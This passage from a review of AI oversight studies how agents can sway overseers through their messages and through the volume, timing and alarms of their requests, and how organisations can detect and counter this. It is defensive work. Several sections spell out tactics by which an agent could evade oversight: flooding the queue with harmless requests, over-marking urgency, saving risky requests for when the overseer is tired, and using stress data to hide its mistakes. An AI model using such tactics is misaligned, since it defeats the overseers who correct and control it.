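Persuading someone with factual claims is not always rational persuasion, because some of the claims may be wrong. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, fact-checking rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate. At that rate, a conversation with 25 claims would contain about five inaccurate ones. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* reports that arguments tended to become less accurate as they became denser with information.

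People don't seem good at noticing this. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), models allowed to lie could increase belief in a conspiracy theory as well as reduce it. Participants rated the models that promoted conspiracies as more informative than those that debunked them. Instructing a model to give only accurate information greatly weakened its ability to promote them. A calm overseer can therefore still approve something dangerous because a long, confident and partly false technical explanation has convinced her.

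Secret influence may also be weaker than people fear. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. For some, the chatbot quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point. Other people used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

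Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force users into an openly persuasive conversation. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues more broadly that AI's success in persuasion studies has not carried over to the real world.

This reasoning is less comforting for oversight. A voter can ignore a chatbot's views on economic policy, and the subject may seldom come up, but an approver has to read the agent's requests, and every request raises the subject on which the agent might influence her. In this respect her situation resembles the single open conversation, though her duty to look for problems may protect her. Models also differ in persuasiveness. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145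 people, in which Claude models were the most persuasive of those tested and Grok the least.

The counter-evidence is also limited because these experiments measured opinions, and many emotional influences on an overseer work without changing her opinions. Fatigue makes her inspect less, and pity makes a shutdown harder for her to carry out. The results are good reason to doubt that psychological techniques are a model's best way to win an argument, but they provide little evidence about whether it can exhaust the person it is arguing with.

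### Influence through the pace and order of work

An AI system can affect its overseer through what it writes to her (the *conversational channel*). It can also affect her through the pace, volume and timing of her work, the design of alarms, and the order in which cases reach her (the *environmental channel*). Someone who read the whole transcript could miss influence through the environmental channel, because every message might be accurate and emotionally neutral.

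Environmental influence resembles nudging, which changes how options are presented without removing any of them. It can also become pressure, as with repeated requests. Farina points out that people manage their emotions partly by choosing their surroundings, for instance by avoiding someone who makes them angry. An approver can't avoid her queue, so she has less of this protection.

A high volume of requests can weaken oversight even if a reviewer never tires. In the earlier example, the alert reviewer caught 84% of dangerous actions, but only 44% when they were ten times rarer among the requests. An agent could make them that rare by asking permission for about ten times as many harmless actions while proposing the same number of dangerous ones.

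Alarms lose their meaning in a similar way. Suppose 10 of an agent's requests are urgent, and it marks those and 90 others as urgent. One mark in ten is then correct. If it marks 490 others instead, only one in fifty is correct. An overseer who learns to stay calm when she sees the mark is reading the evidence correctly, but she will also stay calm when a request really is urgent.

The best evidence on how an AI's speed and volume affect people comes from persuasive conversations rather than approval queues. In a study of nearly 20,000 conversations that Tadepalli describes, AI models moved people's views about 5 points more than elite debaters and professional canvassers did. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) traces this advantage to the speed and volume of the models' information. Coached experts matched the AI when it had to write at a human pace and length.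 A fast, dense reply may therefore give an overseer both more reasons to agree and less chance to check each one.

The order in which decisions come up can have effects that nobody planned. Glöckner simulated a judge who never tired, and refusals still rose before breaks. Likewise, an agent that starts a long task in the morning may regularly need its most important approval late in the afternoon. If training rewards approvals and the agent can see the time, it might also learn to ask when people are tired. This is a conjecture that researchers do not seem to have tested.

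Responsibility for the environmental channel is usually divided. The developer decides which actions need permission, and the agent decides how to break a task into steps and often when to ask for permission. The organisation using the agent decides how many agents one person oversees and how long she works. Each choice can look reasonable even when together they leave her with 400 requests to read in an hour.

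Disclosure is also less useful here. Someone who learns that a compliment was automatic can try to discount it, but she will still be tired after learning that a request arrived at the end of her shift.

### The evidence for each state

In the table, "shown with AI" means that people experienced the state, or behaved as though they did, when dealing with an AI system, not that the state changed an overseer's decision. Anger has some support because companion apps that resisted a goodbye angered some users. But Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot caused little anger, with average ratings below 2 out of 7 even among people who had read its instructions.

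| State | Conversational channel | Environmental channel |
|---|---|---|
| Fear | Shown only without AI, using media clips; models do make appeals to fear, but the feeling was not measured | Shown only without AI, using a whistle or an apparent parking ticket |
| Anger | Shown with AI, in some users of companion apps | Shown with AI as frustration, in a small study of people checking many graded answers quickly |
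| Acute stress | Shown only with people, using an interview panel that showed no reaction | Conjectured, for example from a large backlog with a deadline |
| Calm and reassurance | Conjectured for overseers | Conjectured, for example from a long run of harmless requests |
| Sudden relief | Conjectured, for example when an agent reports that it has fixed a failure | Shown only without AI, when a false alarm ended |
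| Fatigue and habituation | Conjectured | Shown with AI as declining detection and rising approval, though the cause is uncertain |
| Feeling flattered or validated | Shown with AI, using sycophantic chatbots | Conjectured, for example when praise regularly follows quick approvals |
| Sympathy | Shown with robots that objected to being switched off | Conjectured |
| Guilt | Conjectured; models make appeals to guilt, but guilt did not explain why users of companion apps stayed | Conjectured |
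| Attachment | Shown with AI, in users of GPT-4o and AI companions | Conjectured, for example from months of work with the same agent |

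## Detecting that an overseer's judgment has shifted

An organisation may know that its agent can tire or flatter an overseer without knowing whether this has changed her judgment. To find out, it can ask her, take physiological measurements, watch how she works, or slip dangerous requests into her queue and see whether she stops them.

| Evidence | What it measures | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
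| Self-report | Her opinion of her own state or work | She may not have noticed any change |
| Bodily and facial signals | Mostly arousal, or how activated her body is | Different emotions can produce the same reading |
| Behaviour | Time spent, requests approved, evidence opened | The same behaviour can have a good cause or a bad one |
| Seeded test items | The share of known dangers she catches | Results come slowly, and the test items change the job |

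Only seeded test items directly measure the quality of an overseer's decisions. The other methods are faster, but they measure things that may not be related to bad decisions.

### What overseers notice about themselves

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the automatic checks in two, and passed the checks but contained a hidden defect in the other two. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

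Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects for which the researchers had a result. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed to fix the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Halfway through, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had done. The share of hidden defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, but their average confidence barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09. An organisation that tracked only confidence would have missed both the failures and the improvement.

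Asking people how thoroughly they had checked worked better, but only for comparing one person's ratings across tasks. Sixteen participants fixed one hidden defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they succeeded. People who generally rated themselves highly had not checked more than people who gave themselves low ratings. The difference between tasks may also overstate how well the ratings reflect checking, because participants rated themselves after finishing, when those who had found a defect already had a reason to think they had been thorough.

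People are also poor at noticing an AI system's influence on them. Glickman and Sharot (2024) reported experiments with 1,401 people in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. In one experiment, 120 participants estimated what percentage of the dots on a screen were moving to the right, and then saw an algorithm's estimate. One algorithm was accurate, another was about 25 points too high on average, and a third made large random errors. Participants always answered before they saw the algorithm's estimate for that screen, so they could not copy it. Their estimates still drifted about two points towards the biased algorithm's error. In a follow-up with only the biased algorithm, the drift grew with practice.

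Participants said the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but by Glickman and Sharot's measures, the two had influenced them equally. That comparison depends on how one puts a gain in accuracy and a gain in bias on a common scale. The experiment also did not involve emotions, but it suggests that an overseer asked whether her agent has influenced her will think mainly of the times it was right.

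Self-report has one advantage over a heart monitor, because it can reveal why an overseer is upset. She can say, for example, that she is upset about a call from her landlord.

### Heart rate, skin and face

Smartwatches detect stress well in laboratories. In *Extending Stress Detection Reproducibility to Consumer Wearable Sensors*, Amin and Mishra (2025) tested 35 students during standard stressful tasks. For mental arithmetic, the best model using a consumer watch scored 0.961, meaning it would rate a randomly chosen stressful period as more stressful than a randomly chosen calm one about 96% of the time. *Stress Estimation Using Biometric and Activity Indicators* reports that laboratory studies are usually 80 to 97% accurate and describes accuracy in real life as relatively low.

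The evidence from daily life is much more mixed. Sharma, Janakiraman and Chen (2026), in *Machine Learning Frameworks for Wearable-Based Stress Modeling in Naturalistic Settings*, reviewed 34 studies. The most common measure was the F1 score, which is high only if a model finds most stressful periods and most of its alarms are right. The best models scored from 0.23 to 0.90, where 1 is perfect, and the 0.90 came from a study of five people. Two models built on data from 212 hospital workers had accuracies of 58% and 66%, in studies with no obvious flaws in how they split their data.

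Some of the better results are probably inflated. In 13 of the 28 studies where the problem could arise, the training and test sets may both have included data from the same person. A model tested this way can do well by learning that person's habits, and would do worse on an overseer whose data was not in the training set.

A mediocre detector is also of little use when the state it is meant to detect is uncommon. Suppose an overseer is stressed for one hour in ten, and a detector flags 70% of her stressed hours and 30% of her calm ones. Over 100 hours, it would flag 7 stressed hours and 27 calm ones, so about four in five alarms would be false.

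A smartwatch's stress score may not reflect how stressed its wearer feels. In *Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data*, Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues followed 781 students who wore a Garmin watch for three months and answered short surveys several times a day. When a student's stress rating rose by one point, the watch's stress score rose by about half a point on a scale of 0 to 100. The score was about 19 points higher at midday than in the morning, regardless of how stressed the student felt. The watch's data matched students' reports of tiredness somewhat better, though still weakly, and matched their reports of sleep better still.

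One reason is that these devices measure arousal. The heart beats faster when a person is afraid, excited or climbing stairs. In *Are you stressed or just excited?*, a study of 95 students over 28 days, the Garmin stress score was associated with moderately and highly intense positive emotions but not with negative ones.

Researchers have long disagreed about whether each emotion has its own bodily pattern, which *Context-aware experience sampling reveals the scale of variation in affective experience* calls the "fingerprints hypothesis". *Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions* cites a meta-analysis that could not confirm such patterns. *Dynamic autonomic nervous system states arise during emotions* describes the opposing view, that the nervous system produces a distinct pattern for each emotion. Even if that view is right, a commercial watch that reduces its measurements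 to one score would discard the pattern.

Fear and anger can have opposite effects on risk-taking, so a racing heart doesn't show whether an overseer has become more cautious or less. Facial muscle activity is a better indicator than skin conductance of whether a feeling is pleasant, but fear and anger are both unpleasant, so pleasantness doesn't distinguish them. An overseer whom an agent has falsely reassured may be calm and show no signs that would trigger an alarm.

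Dissanayake and colleagues tested bodily signals in people as they reviewed an agent's work. Heart and breathing measures from a watch did not distinguish the tasks where people fixed a hidden defect from those where they missed it. Eye movements initially seemed to distinguish them, but most of the differences disappeared and one reversed when the researchers compared each person's successes with their own failures.

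### How an overseer works

An organisation can learn more from records of the work itself. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest checking whether reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, whether the overseer disagrees with the agent less often as she tires, and whether she asks for more information when the stakes rise.

There is some evidence that the time people spend on a task is informative. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Part of that gap must be the time it took to make the repair. People also went without typing for 62% of the time on tasks where they succeeded, compared with 43% where they failed, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. A monitor that treated pauses in typing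 as inattention would have rated people as less attentive on the tasks where they succeeded.

Counting how much evidence an overseer opens can mislead, because some checks cannot reveal the problem. In 65 of the 71 tasks with a hidden defect, people did at least one check beyond the compulsory one, but often that check could not have exposed the defect. In one task, the agent's code added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would show nothing wrong, whereas testing a charge with an equal refund would give a nonzero balance when the correct balance was zero. Only 35 of the 71 attempts produced evidence that could reveal the defect, and in five of those the person looked at the evidence and did not recognise the defect.

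A rising approval rate, as in the seven-month study of code reviewers by Yu and colleagues, can mean either that people are reading less carefully or that the agent has improved.

Overseers may also adapt to whatever the organisation measures. Mitchell and colleagues mention Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less useful once people aim at it. An approver who knows her employer times her reviews can open a request, answer her email for two minutes, then click "approve".

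### Seeded test items

Airports have tested baggage screeners with fake threats for decades. Software adds an image of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag, records whether the screener reports it, and immediately tells her the result. At many European airports, a screener who catches too few of these must retrain and pass a test before she returns to work. An organisation can test an approver similarly by planting a dangerous request that has no effect if she approves it, as Anthropic did with its 1,053 testers.

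Suppose a reviewer normally catches 80% of planted requests, or seeds, and has slipped to 60%. If every seed is equally hard and she judges each one independently, the chance that she catches at most *k* of *n* seeds is

P(X ≤ *k*) = Σ C(*n*, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over *i* from 0 to *k*,

where *p* is the share she catches on average and C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* seeds from *n*. With 20 seeds and an alarm at 12 or fewer caught, the alarm would go off for about 3% of normal reviewers and 58% of impaired ones. The table keeps the rate of false alarms at about 3% and varies the number of seeds.

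| Seeds | Alarm if she catches | Normal reviewer flagged | Impaired reviewer flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 or fewer | 3% | 37% |
| 20 | 12 or fewer | 3% | 58% |
| 50 | 34 or fewer | 3% | 90% |
| 100 | 72 or fewer | 3% | Over 99% |

Research on baggage screening also suggests that scoring one person reliably takes about 100 projected images, and that the images must be hard enough. However, *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* describes the reliability of such scores as still poorly researched.

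Seeds are a poor way to detect a passing mood because the results come in slowly. If an approver reads 400 requests a day and 1 in 100 is a seed, she gets four seeds a day and needs five days to reach 20. An hour of anger would probably pass without a seed. Even a bad half-day that affected 2 of her 20 seeds would raise the chance of an alarm only from 3% to 5%.

Seeded tests are much better at detecting a lasting decline, because the organisation can repeat them. Over three batches of 20 seeds, an impaired reviewer has a 93% chance of setting off at least one alarm. But a reviewer whose performance never changes has about an 80% chance of at least one false alarm in 50 batches, which is roughly a year of work. One alarm is a reason to look more closely, but treating it as proof of a decline would be unfair.

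Seeds also differ in difficulty, which the formula doesn't account for. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, the share of people who fixed the hidden defects ranged from 8% to 75%, depending on the task. If one week's seeds happened to be hard, an alert reviewer could look impaired.

A catch rate alone can't distinguish a change in sensitivity from a change in response criterion, so the organisation should also record how often the overseer stops harmless requests. Suppose her catch rate falls from 80% to 60%. If the share of harmless requests she stops also falls, from 16% to about 6%, her response criterion has risen. If that share stays at 16%, her sensitivity has fallen.

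Planting dangerous requests as seeds makes danger seem more common. Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is really dangerous and the organisation adds about nine seeds, so that 1 in 100 appears dangerous. For the alert reviewer in the earlier examples, the best threshold would fall from 2.2 to 1.0. She would then catch 84% of the real dangers instead of 44%, but she would also stop about 159 of every 1,000 harmless requests instead of about 16. If the organisation planted seeds only during an annual audit, it could end up testing her when she is more watchful than she is for the rest of the year.

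Telling the reviewer her result may also change her behaviour. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the defect. Only six people were in the second situation, so this is weak evidence. If the finding holds up, telling a reviewer that she missed a seed might make her more careful for a very short time, and testing her with another seed soon afterwards would overstate how careful she usually is.

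### Monitoring the AI system

An organisation can also look for signs of influence in the agent's behaviour. Mitchell and colleagues propose a "style-fatigue covariance" analysis, which checks whether an agent's style changes as its overseer tires. For instance, its messages might become more confident or easier to skim.

For each request, the organisation would record a feature of the message, such as its length, and a sign of fatigue, such as how many hours the overseer has worked. The covariance is the average of

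(length − average length) × (hours − average hours).

The correlation between message length and time into the shift is negative if messages tend to get shorter as the shift goes on, positive if they tend to get longer, and near zero if the two are unrelated. The same calculation works for the amount of praise in a message or how risky the requests are.

Mitchell and colleagues worry about this because of how developers train agents. A tired overseer may approve a request because its summary reads smoothly. If training treats her approval as success, it rewards smooth summaries, which make careful review less likely. They propose the analysis but do not report trying it.

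Its main advantage is that every request provides data, whereas seeds are rare. With about 800 independent requests, an organisation would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a correlation as weak as 0.1. An approver who handles 400 requests a day reaches 800 in two days, but collecting enough independent data would take longer because requests from the same shift resemble one another.

A correlation between the time of day and the agent's messages can have several explanations. Messages might get shorter in the afternoon because the agent has finished explaining a task and is reporting routine steps. The overseer may also write more curtly when she is tired, and the agent may match her. To separate these explanations, the organisation could run a controlled test in which copies of the agent get the same task and evidence, and only the time of day or the apparent tiredness of the overseer's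 messages varies. If the copies then wrote different requests, the task could not be the reason.

This kind of monitoring can find a problem before it affects anyone, and it needs little information about the overseer beyond her working hours. But it can't show that her judgment has changed, and it can miss an agent that wears her out without varying its style.

### What European law allows

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned using AI systems to infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. In its 2025 guidelines on prohibited AI practices, the European Commission interprets the ban as covering inferences from biometric data, meaning data about a person's body or physical behaviour. The guidelines do not bind courts.

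| What the employer does | Likely position under the ban |
|---|---|
| Uses AI to infer anger or anxiety from an overseer's pulse or face | Prohibited, unless an exception applies |
| Uses AI to infer frustration from the rhythm of her typing | Prohibited, unless an exception applies |
| Uses AI to infer irritation from the wording of her messages | Outside the ban, because text is not biometric data |
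| Uses AI to detect fatigue | Outside the ban, because the Act treats fatigue as a physical state |
| Records decision times, approvals and missed seeds | Outside the ban, if no system infers an emotion from biometric data |

The exceptions are narrow. According to the Commission, "safety" means protecting life and health, not property. An employer might therefore be able to justify monitoring someone who oversees an AI system in a chemical plant, but probably not someone who approves changes to a payment system. The Commission also says the exceptions do not permit general monitoring of stress at work, so giving every overseer a stress-tracking watch would be hard to defend.

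An employer may not use an AI system to infer an approver's frustration from how she types, but this ban would not cover the agent inferring it from what she writes. Data protection law still applies to both kinds of inference.

Even monitoring that the ban allows raises ethical objections. Sharma and colleagues warn that employers could use stress profiles in personnel decisions, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that their own proposals for tracking behaviour are a form of workplace surveillance. Surveillance might also distort the judgment it is supposed to protect. An overseer who thinks she could lose her job over a bad week has a new fear that could affect how she judges every request, and a reason to hide her tiredness from anyone who could help.

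### If the AI system can see the data

Monitoring an overseer for tiredness or stress also records when an agent could most easily get a risky request past her. An agent with access to that data could save its riskiest requests for those moments.

In a small virtual-reality experiment by Wei and colleagues, a chatbot received people's heart rate and pupil size. The experiment is weak evidence that such data makes an AI system more influential.

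Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an agent could assess its user's behaviour and adjust how it engages with her to avoid overloading her. They also warn that an agent able to predict what its overseer won't inspect could choose plans, explanations or timing that hide its mistakes. Both uses depend on much the same information, so an organisation that supplies it to prevent overload cannot easily stop the agent from using it to hide mistakes.

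Keeping the monitoring data in a separate system would help, but an agent with broad access to a company's network might still read it. The agent could also infer a reviewer's condition from how the organisation responds, for example if a second name appears on approvals only when the monitor shows that the first reviewer is tired. Some of the information is available even without monitoring, since an agent can usually see how quickly the reviewer answers and what time it is.

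## Protecting judgment through procedure and design

An organisation can act to protect an overseer's judgment without first proving that an agent has shifted it. It can change the agent's messages, help the overseer manage her feelings, set rules for how she decides, or change her hours and duties.

Remedies that rely on an overseer's own effort have a poor record. *Emotions and Decision Making*, a manuscript of the 35-year review by Lerner, Li and colleagues, reports that incidental emotions, those unrelated to the decision, affect choices even when people have real money at stake. In one experiment, disgust made participants want to get rid of their possessions even though researchers had warned them that it might. Lerner, Li and colleagues therefore favour changing how people encounter a choice, which can help even those who are too busy or upset to monitor their own reasoning. Mitchell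 and colleagues point out that breaks, rotation and audits keep working even as an overseer's judgment gets worse.

### Plainer messages

An agent could make every request in a fixed form that lists the action, its effects, whether it is reversible, the evidence for and against it, and finally a recommendation. The form would leave no room for compliments or pleas. It should also limit length, since coached human experts were as persuasive as an AI once the AI had to write at a human pace and length.

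Researchers don't seem to have tested such a form on overseers. Removing praise might achieve little by itself, because a warm tone made no significant difference in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, but taking the person's side did. The most useful part of the form is probably the evidence against the action, which an agent seeking permission may otherwise leave out. A separate program should fill in whatever it can, such as the list of files a command would change, so that the overseer doesn't mistake the agent's errors for facts.

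Developers can also train models to be less sycophantic, though users may not appreciate the change. Naveed and Fain's "objective" persona gave more correct answers under pressure, but people trusted it less than the default. Warning labels are easier to add, but they lowered people's trust in a sycophantic chatbot without clearly reducing its influence.

Plain wording is a drawback when alarm is warranted, because overseers must be able to tell a report of an intruder from a request to rename a file. The organisation could define a few levels of urgency in advance, reserve the highest for serious harm expected within the hour, and check each month how often the agent used that level correctly.

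### Naming the source of a feeling

Schwarz and Clore (2003), in *Mood as Information*, look back on two experiments they published in 1983, which tested whether people stop relying on a mood once they can blame it on something irrelevant. In one, students sat in a small, dark, soundproofed room and described a happy or sad event from their lives in detail, then rated how satisfied they were with life. Those who described a sad event gave lower ratings, but the effect shrank if the experimenters had told them that the room made people tense and depressed. In the other, students interviewed by phone were more satisfied with their lives on sunny days than on rainy ones, unless the interviewer first asked about the weather.

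Schwarz and Clore propose that people judge something partly by asking themselves how they feel about it, and treat whatever they feel as relevant unless they have reason to doubt that it is. An overseer deciding whether a command is safe may do the same, so reminding her that she slept badly could help her question whether her feeling is about the command.

In both experiments, however, the reminder affected only people in a bad mood. If that pattern holds for overseers, naming the source of a feeling will do little against flattery or false reassurance, because these feel good. An explanation can also work even if it is false, since the room had not caused the students' sadness. An agent might lead an overseer to dismiss a warranted alarm by telling her she was probably just tired. Any question about her feelings should therefore come from a form or a colleague, never from the agent.

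The weather result is also disputed. Lucas and Lawless (2013) found no reliable link between weather and life satisfaction in data from more than a million Americans. The research blog Data Colada reports Schwarz's objection that the 1983 study was about misattribution, not weather. His objection is fair, but if moods barely affect a judgment, there is little to correct. *The Influence of Affective State on Subjective-Report Measurements* found that induced moods had little or no effect on people's answers about their work, health and personality.

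A study of anxiety provides a more direct test, because its participants had to make choices. In *The Emotionally Intelligent Decision Maker*, Yip and Côté (2013) measured how well people understood emotions, including what causes them. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, describes two experiments. In the first, 108 students had a minute to prepare either a speech, which they believed the researchers would film, or a shopping list. They then chose between $1 and a one-in-ten chance of $10. In the second, 132 people prepared a speech or a list and then decided whether to ask for information about a flu vaccination. The researchers counted declining as the riskier choice, and they told some of these participants that preparing a speech makes people anxious.

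| People preparing a speech | Riskier choice, lower emotional understanding | Riskier choice, higher emotional understanding |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 16.7% | 48.3% |
| Second experiment, not told the source of their anxiety | 7.3% | 65.9% |
| Second experiment, told the source | 46% | 49.8% |

Telling people why they were anxious removed almost all of the gap. The exact percentages are uncertain because the second experiment had only about 33 people in each of its four groups.

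People with lower emotional understanding took more risk once they knew the source of their anxiety. An approver who is on edge because of her landlord might approve more requests once she realises this. That is an improvement if she had been blocking harmless ones, but an organisation shouldn't expect identifying the source of anxiety to make everyone more careful. Yip suggests people ask themselves what they feel, what is causing it, and whether it is relevant to the decision, which takes less than a minute. Côté thinks adults can learn to understand emotions better, although there is little evidence yet for such training.

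### Changing the feeling

Telling an overseer to hide her fear is a bad idea. Suppression does little to reduce the feeling and impairs memory for the details of what provoked it (*Emotions and Decision Making*), and an incident responder needs those details.

Reappraisal, or changing how one interprets an event, works better. *Emotion in organizational judgment and decision making* (Dorison, Klusowski and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment with Jewish Israelis shortly before a Palestinian bid for recognition at the United Nations. Half of them spent 30 minutes practising a cold, detached response to pictures that provoke anger. After the vote, the trained group supported humanitarian over military policies more than the untrained group did, and the difference remained five months later.

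The experiment measured political preferences, which have no correct answer, so it can't show that reappraisal makes judgments more accurate. Reappraising fear could even make an overseer too willing to take risks. In a laboratory experiment, researchers induced fear and disgust, and people who reappraised these emotions took more risks in a balloon game.

Using one emotion to cancel another's effect is also possible. For example, gratitude makes people more patient for money, while sadness makes them less so. This seems unwise for overseers, because nobody knows how large either effect would be on a given day, and the overseer might feel grateful to the agent.

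### Accountability before the decision

Lerner, Goldberg and Tetlock (1998), in *Sober Second Thought*, tested whether anger affects people's judgments less when they expect to have to justify them. Participants watched either a video that provoked anger or a neutral one, then decided who was responsible for the harm in fictional legal cases and how severe the punishment should be. Angry participants considered less information and chose harsher punishments. Those who expected to justify their decisions considered more information, and their anger had less effect. This held in four cases that differed in the type and severity of harm.

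The accountable participants felt as angry as the others but relied on better evidence, so an organisation may be able to protect an overseer's decision without changing her mood.

Only some kinds of accountability improve judgment. According to Dorison and colleagues, people think most self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will answer to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience must also be well informed, care about accuracy, care more about the decision process than the result, and have a legitimate reason to ask. Philip Tetlock explains in an interview (Beck, 2017, *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*) that most forms of accountability don't meet this goal. People who know what their audience thinks tend to agree with it, and people who must defend something they can't undo focus on proving they were right.

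An approver who answers to a product manager eager to launch by Friday is likely to become more lenient. If an approval turns out badly, someone else should decide whether to reverse it, because the original approver has a reason to defend it.

An approver cannot justify 400 decisions a day to a panel. The organisation could instead tell her each morning that the panel will pick three of her decisions at random and ask how she reached them. This approach is untested.

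### Rules, defaults and delays

An organisation can make some decisions before the overseer is frightened or flattered. A stopping rule should name something observable, such as an agent sending customer records to an unapproved address. A rule like "Stop it if it seems dangerous" lets the overseer's emotional state affect the decision. The robot experiments offer some indirect support, since people switched off a pleading robot more reliably when they were told to than when they had a choice. No set of rules can cover every danger, so the overseer also needs the authority to stop a system for other reasons.

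Defaults are another way to settle a decision in advance. If unanswered requests expire, an overseer who is too tired to read one can ignore it, and the only harm is a delay. *Emotions and Decision Making* argues that good defaults are especially valuable when happiness or anger makes people think less deeply.

Waiting gives a feeling time to fade, and some US states make people wait before they can buy a gun or get married. The same review cites an experiment in which anger changed people's decisions immediately but not after ten minutes, though it warns that such cases may be rare. Ten minutes would not be enough for acute stress, since cortisol takes longer to peak. People rarely choose to wait, because strong emotions push them to act at once, so the software has to impose the delay.

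Delay can be dangerous in an emergency, mostly when it postpones stopping an agent. An overseer should be able to pause the agent instantly, and should have to wait only before restarting it, giving it new powers, or letting it do something irreversible.

The hard case is an agent that asks for control of every user account to shut out an intruder, because approving the request is itself the emergency measure. In that example, the chance that the agent would misuse the accounts added 8 units of expected harm. Suppose a ten-minute check would prevent a quarter of that harm, or 2 units, but would let a real attack do 10 more units of damage. The check is worthwhile only if the chance of a real attack is below 20%. The overseer's calm estimate was 5%, so she should wait for the check unless a separate monitoring tool confirms the attack.

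### Making the overseer think first

A *cognitive forcing function* makes people think when they make a decision. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three versions with 199 people choosing ingredients to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal. Depending on the version, participants had to ask for the AI's advice, wait for it, or make their own choice before seeing it. They followed wrong advice less often than people who immediately saw a recommendation with an explanation.

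This is some of the best evidence for any remedy, because the participants were using an AI's advice. But they liked the most effective designs least, and the benefit went mainly to people who enjoy thinking hard. The experiment was also too short to show whether the effect lasts.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest related measures for agents, including asking the overseer at high-stakes moments what evidence would change their mind. The question should appear rarely, because an approver who saw it 400 times a day would probably soon type "none" without thinking.

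### Why a second reviewer must be insulated

Two reviewers can catch dangers that one would miss, but only if they don't miss all the same ones. If each misses 30% of dangerous requests and their misses are independent, the share missed by both is 9% (0.3 × 0.3).

Now suppose both read the same message from an agent, and half of these messages put them in a bad state, such as false reassurance. In that state each reviewer misses 50% of the dangerous requests, and otherwise 10%. Each still misses 30% on average, but together they miss

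0.5 × (0.5 × 0.5) + 0.5 × (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.125 + 0.005 = 13%.

The extra 4 percentage points arise because the reviewers are at their worst at the same time. Testing each reviewer separately would not reveal the problem, since each one's average is still 30%.

| Reviewers | Dangerous requests that all of them miss |
|---|---|
| Two, with independent misses of 30% each | 9% |
| Two who read the same message | 13% |
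| Three who read the same message | 6.3% |
| Two, one of whom never sees the message and always misses 10% | 3% |

Under these assumptions, insulating one of two reviewers helps more than adding a third who reads the same message. The insulated reviewer judges independently and also stays out of the bad state.

An AI agent can still influence a second reviewer who is kept away from its chat window. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) treats human oversight as part of a system's attack surface, the points where someone could interfere with it. The paper maps what reaches the overseer, including operating data from the AI system, reports from its users, decision support from monitoring software, and instructions from management. An organisation could draw such a map for each reviewer and look for shared routes. For example, if the monitoring software displays summaries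 that the agent wrote, both reviewers are reading the agent's words. A worried colleague can also pass on that worry, so the reviewers should decide before they talk to each other.

A second reviewer insulated from the conversation has less context and may not recognise a danger that was obvious from it. Needless stops also increase if either reviewer can block a request. The alert reviewer in the earlier examples stopped 16% of safe actions, and two such reviewers making independent mistakes would stop 29%. A second reviewer therefore makes most sense for the few actions that are irreversible.

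### Hours, rotation and separate roles

US nuclear plants offer a working model for managing tiredness. In 2008, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission added limits on working hours to its fitness-for-duty rule, 10 CFR Part 26. The limits applied to workers such as control room operators:

- at most 16 hours of work in any 24, 26 in any 48, and 72 in any seven days;
- normally at least 10 hours off between shifts;
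- at least one break of 34 hours in any nine days.

A plant could waive these limits only to deal with a threat to safety or security, and only after a supervisor had assessed the worker face to face. Workers could also declare themselves too tired to work safely. The employer could not conclude that someone was fit merely because her hours were within the limits.

An AI company shouldn't copy the numbers, which would allow a 72-hour week, but the structure is more useful. Fixed limits protect people who don't realise how much lack of sleep has impaired them, and the right to declare oneself tired covers poor sleep that timesheets don't record. However, limits on hours address exhaustion, not habituation. The Swedish nurses made much the same decisions late in a shift as early in one, so shortening ordinary shifts might achieve little.

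To reduce habituation, Mitchell and colleagues propose moving people between tasks, or between versions of a task with and without AI. Rotation would also limit attachment, since nobody would work with the same agent for months. But a newcomer doesn't know what is normal for the agent. Limiting the number of requests might also help, though in Turan's simulation it did so only because an automated guard was good at choosing which requests to leave out.

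Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that overseers not benefit from the output they approve, and that employers drop targets that reward volume. The first recommendation is hard to follow in everyday work, because the approver is usually the person who wants the agent to finish the task. It is more practical for release decisions and changes to important systems.

### What a better interface changed

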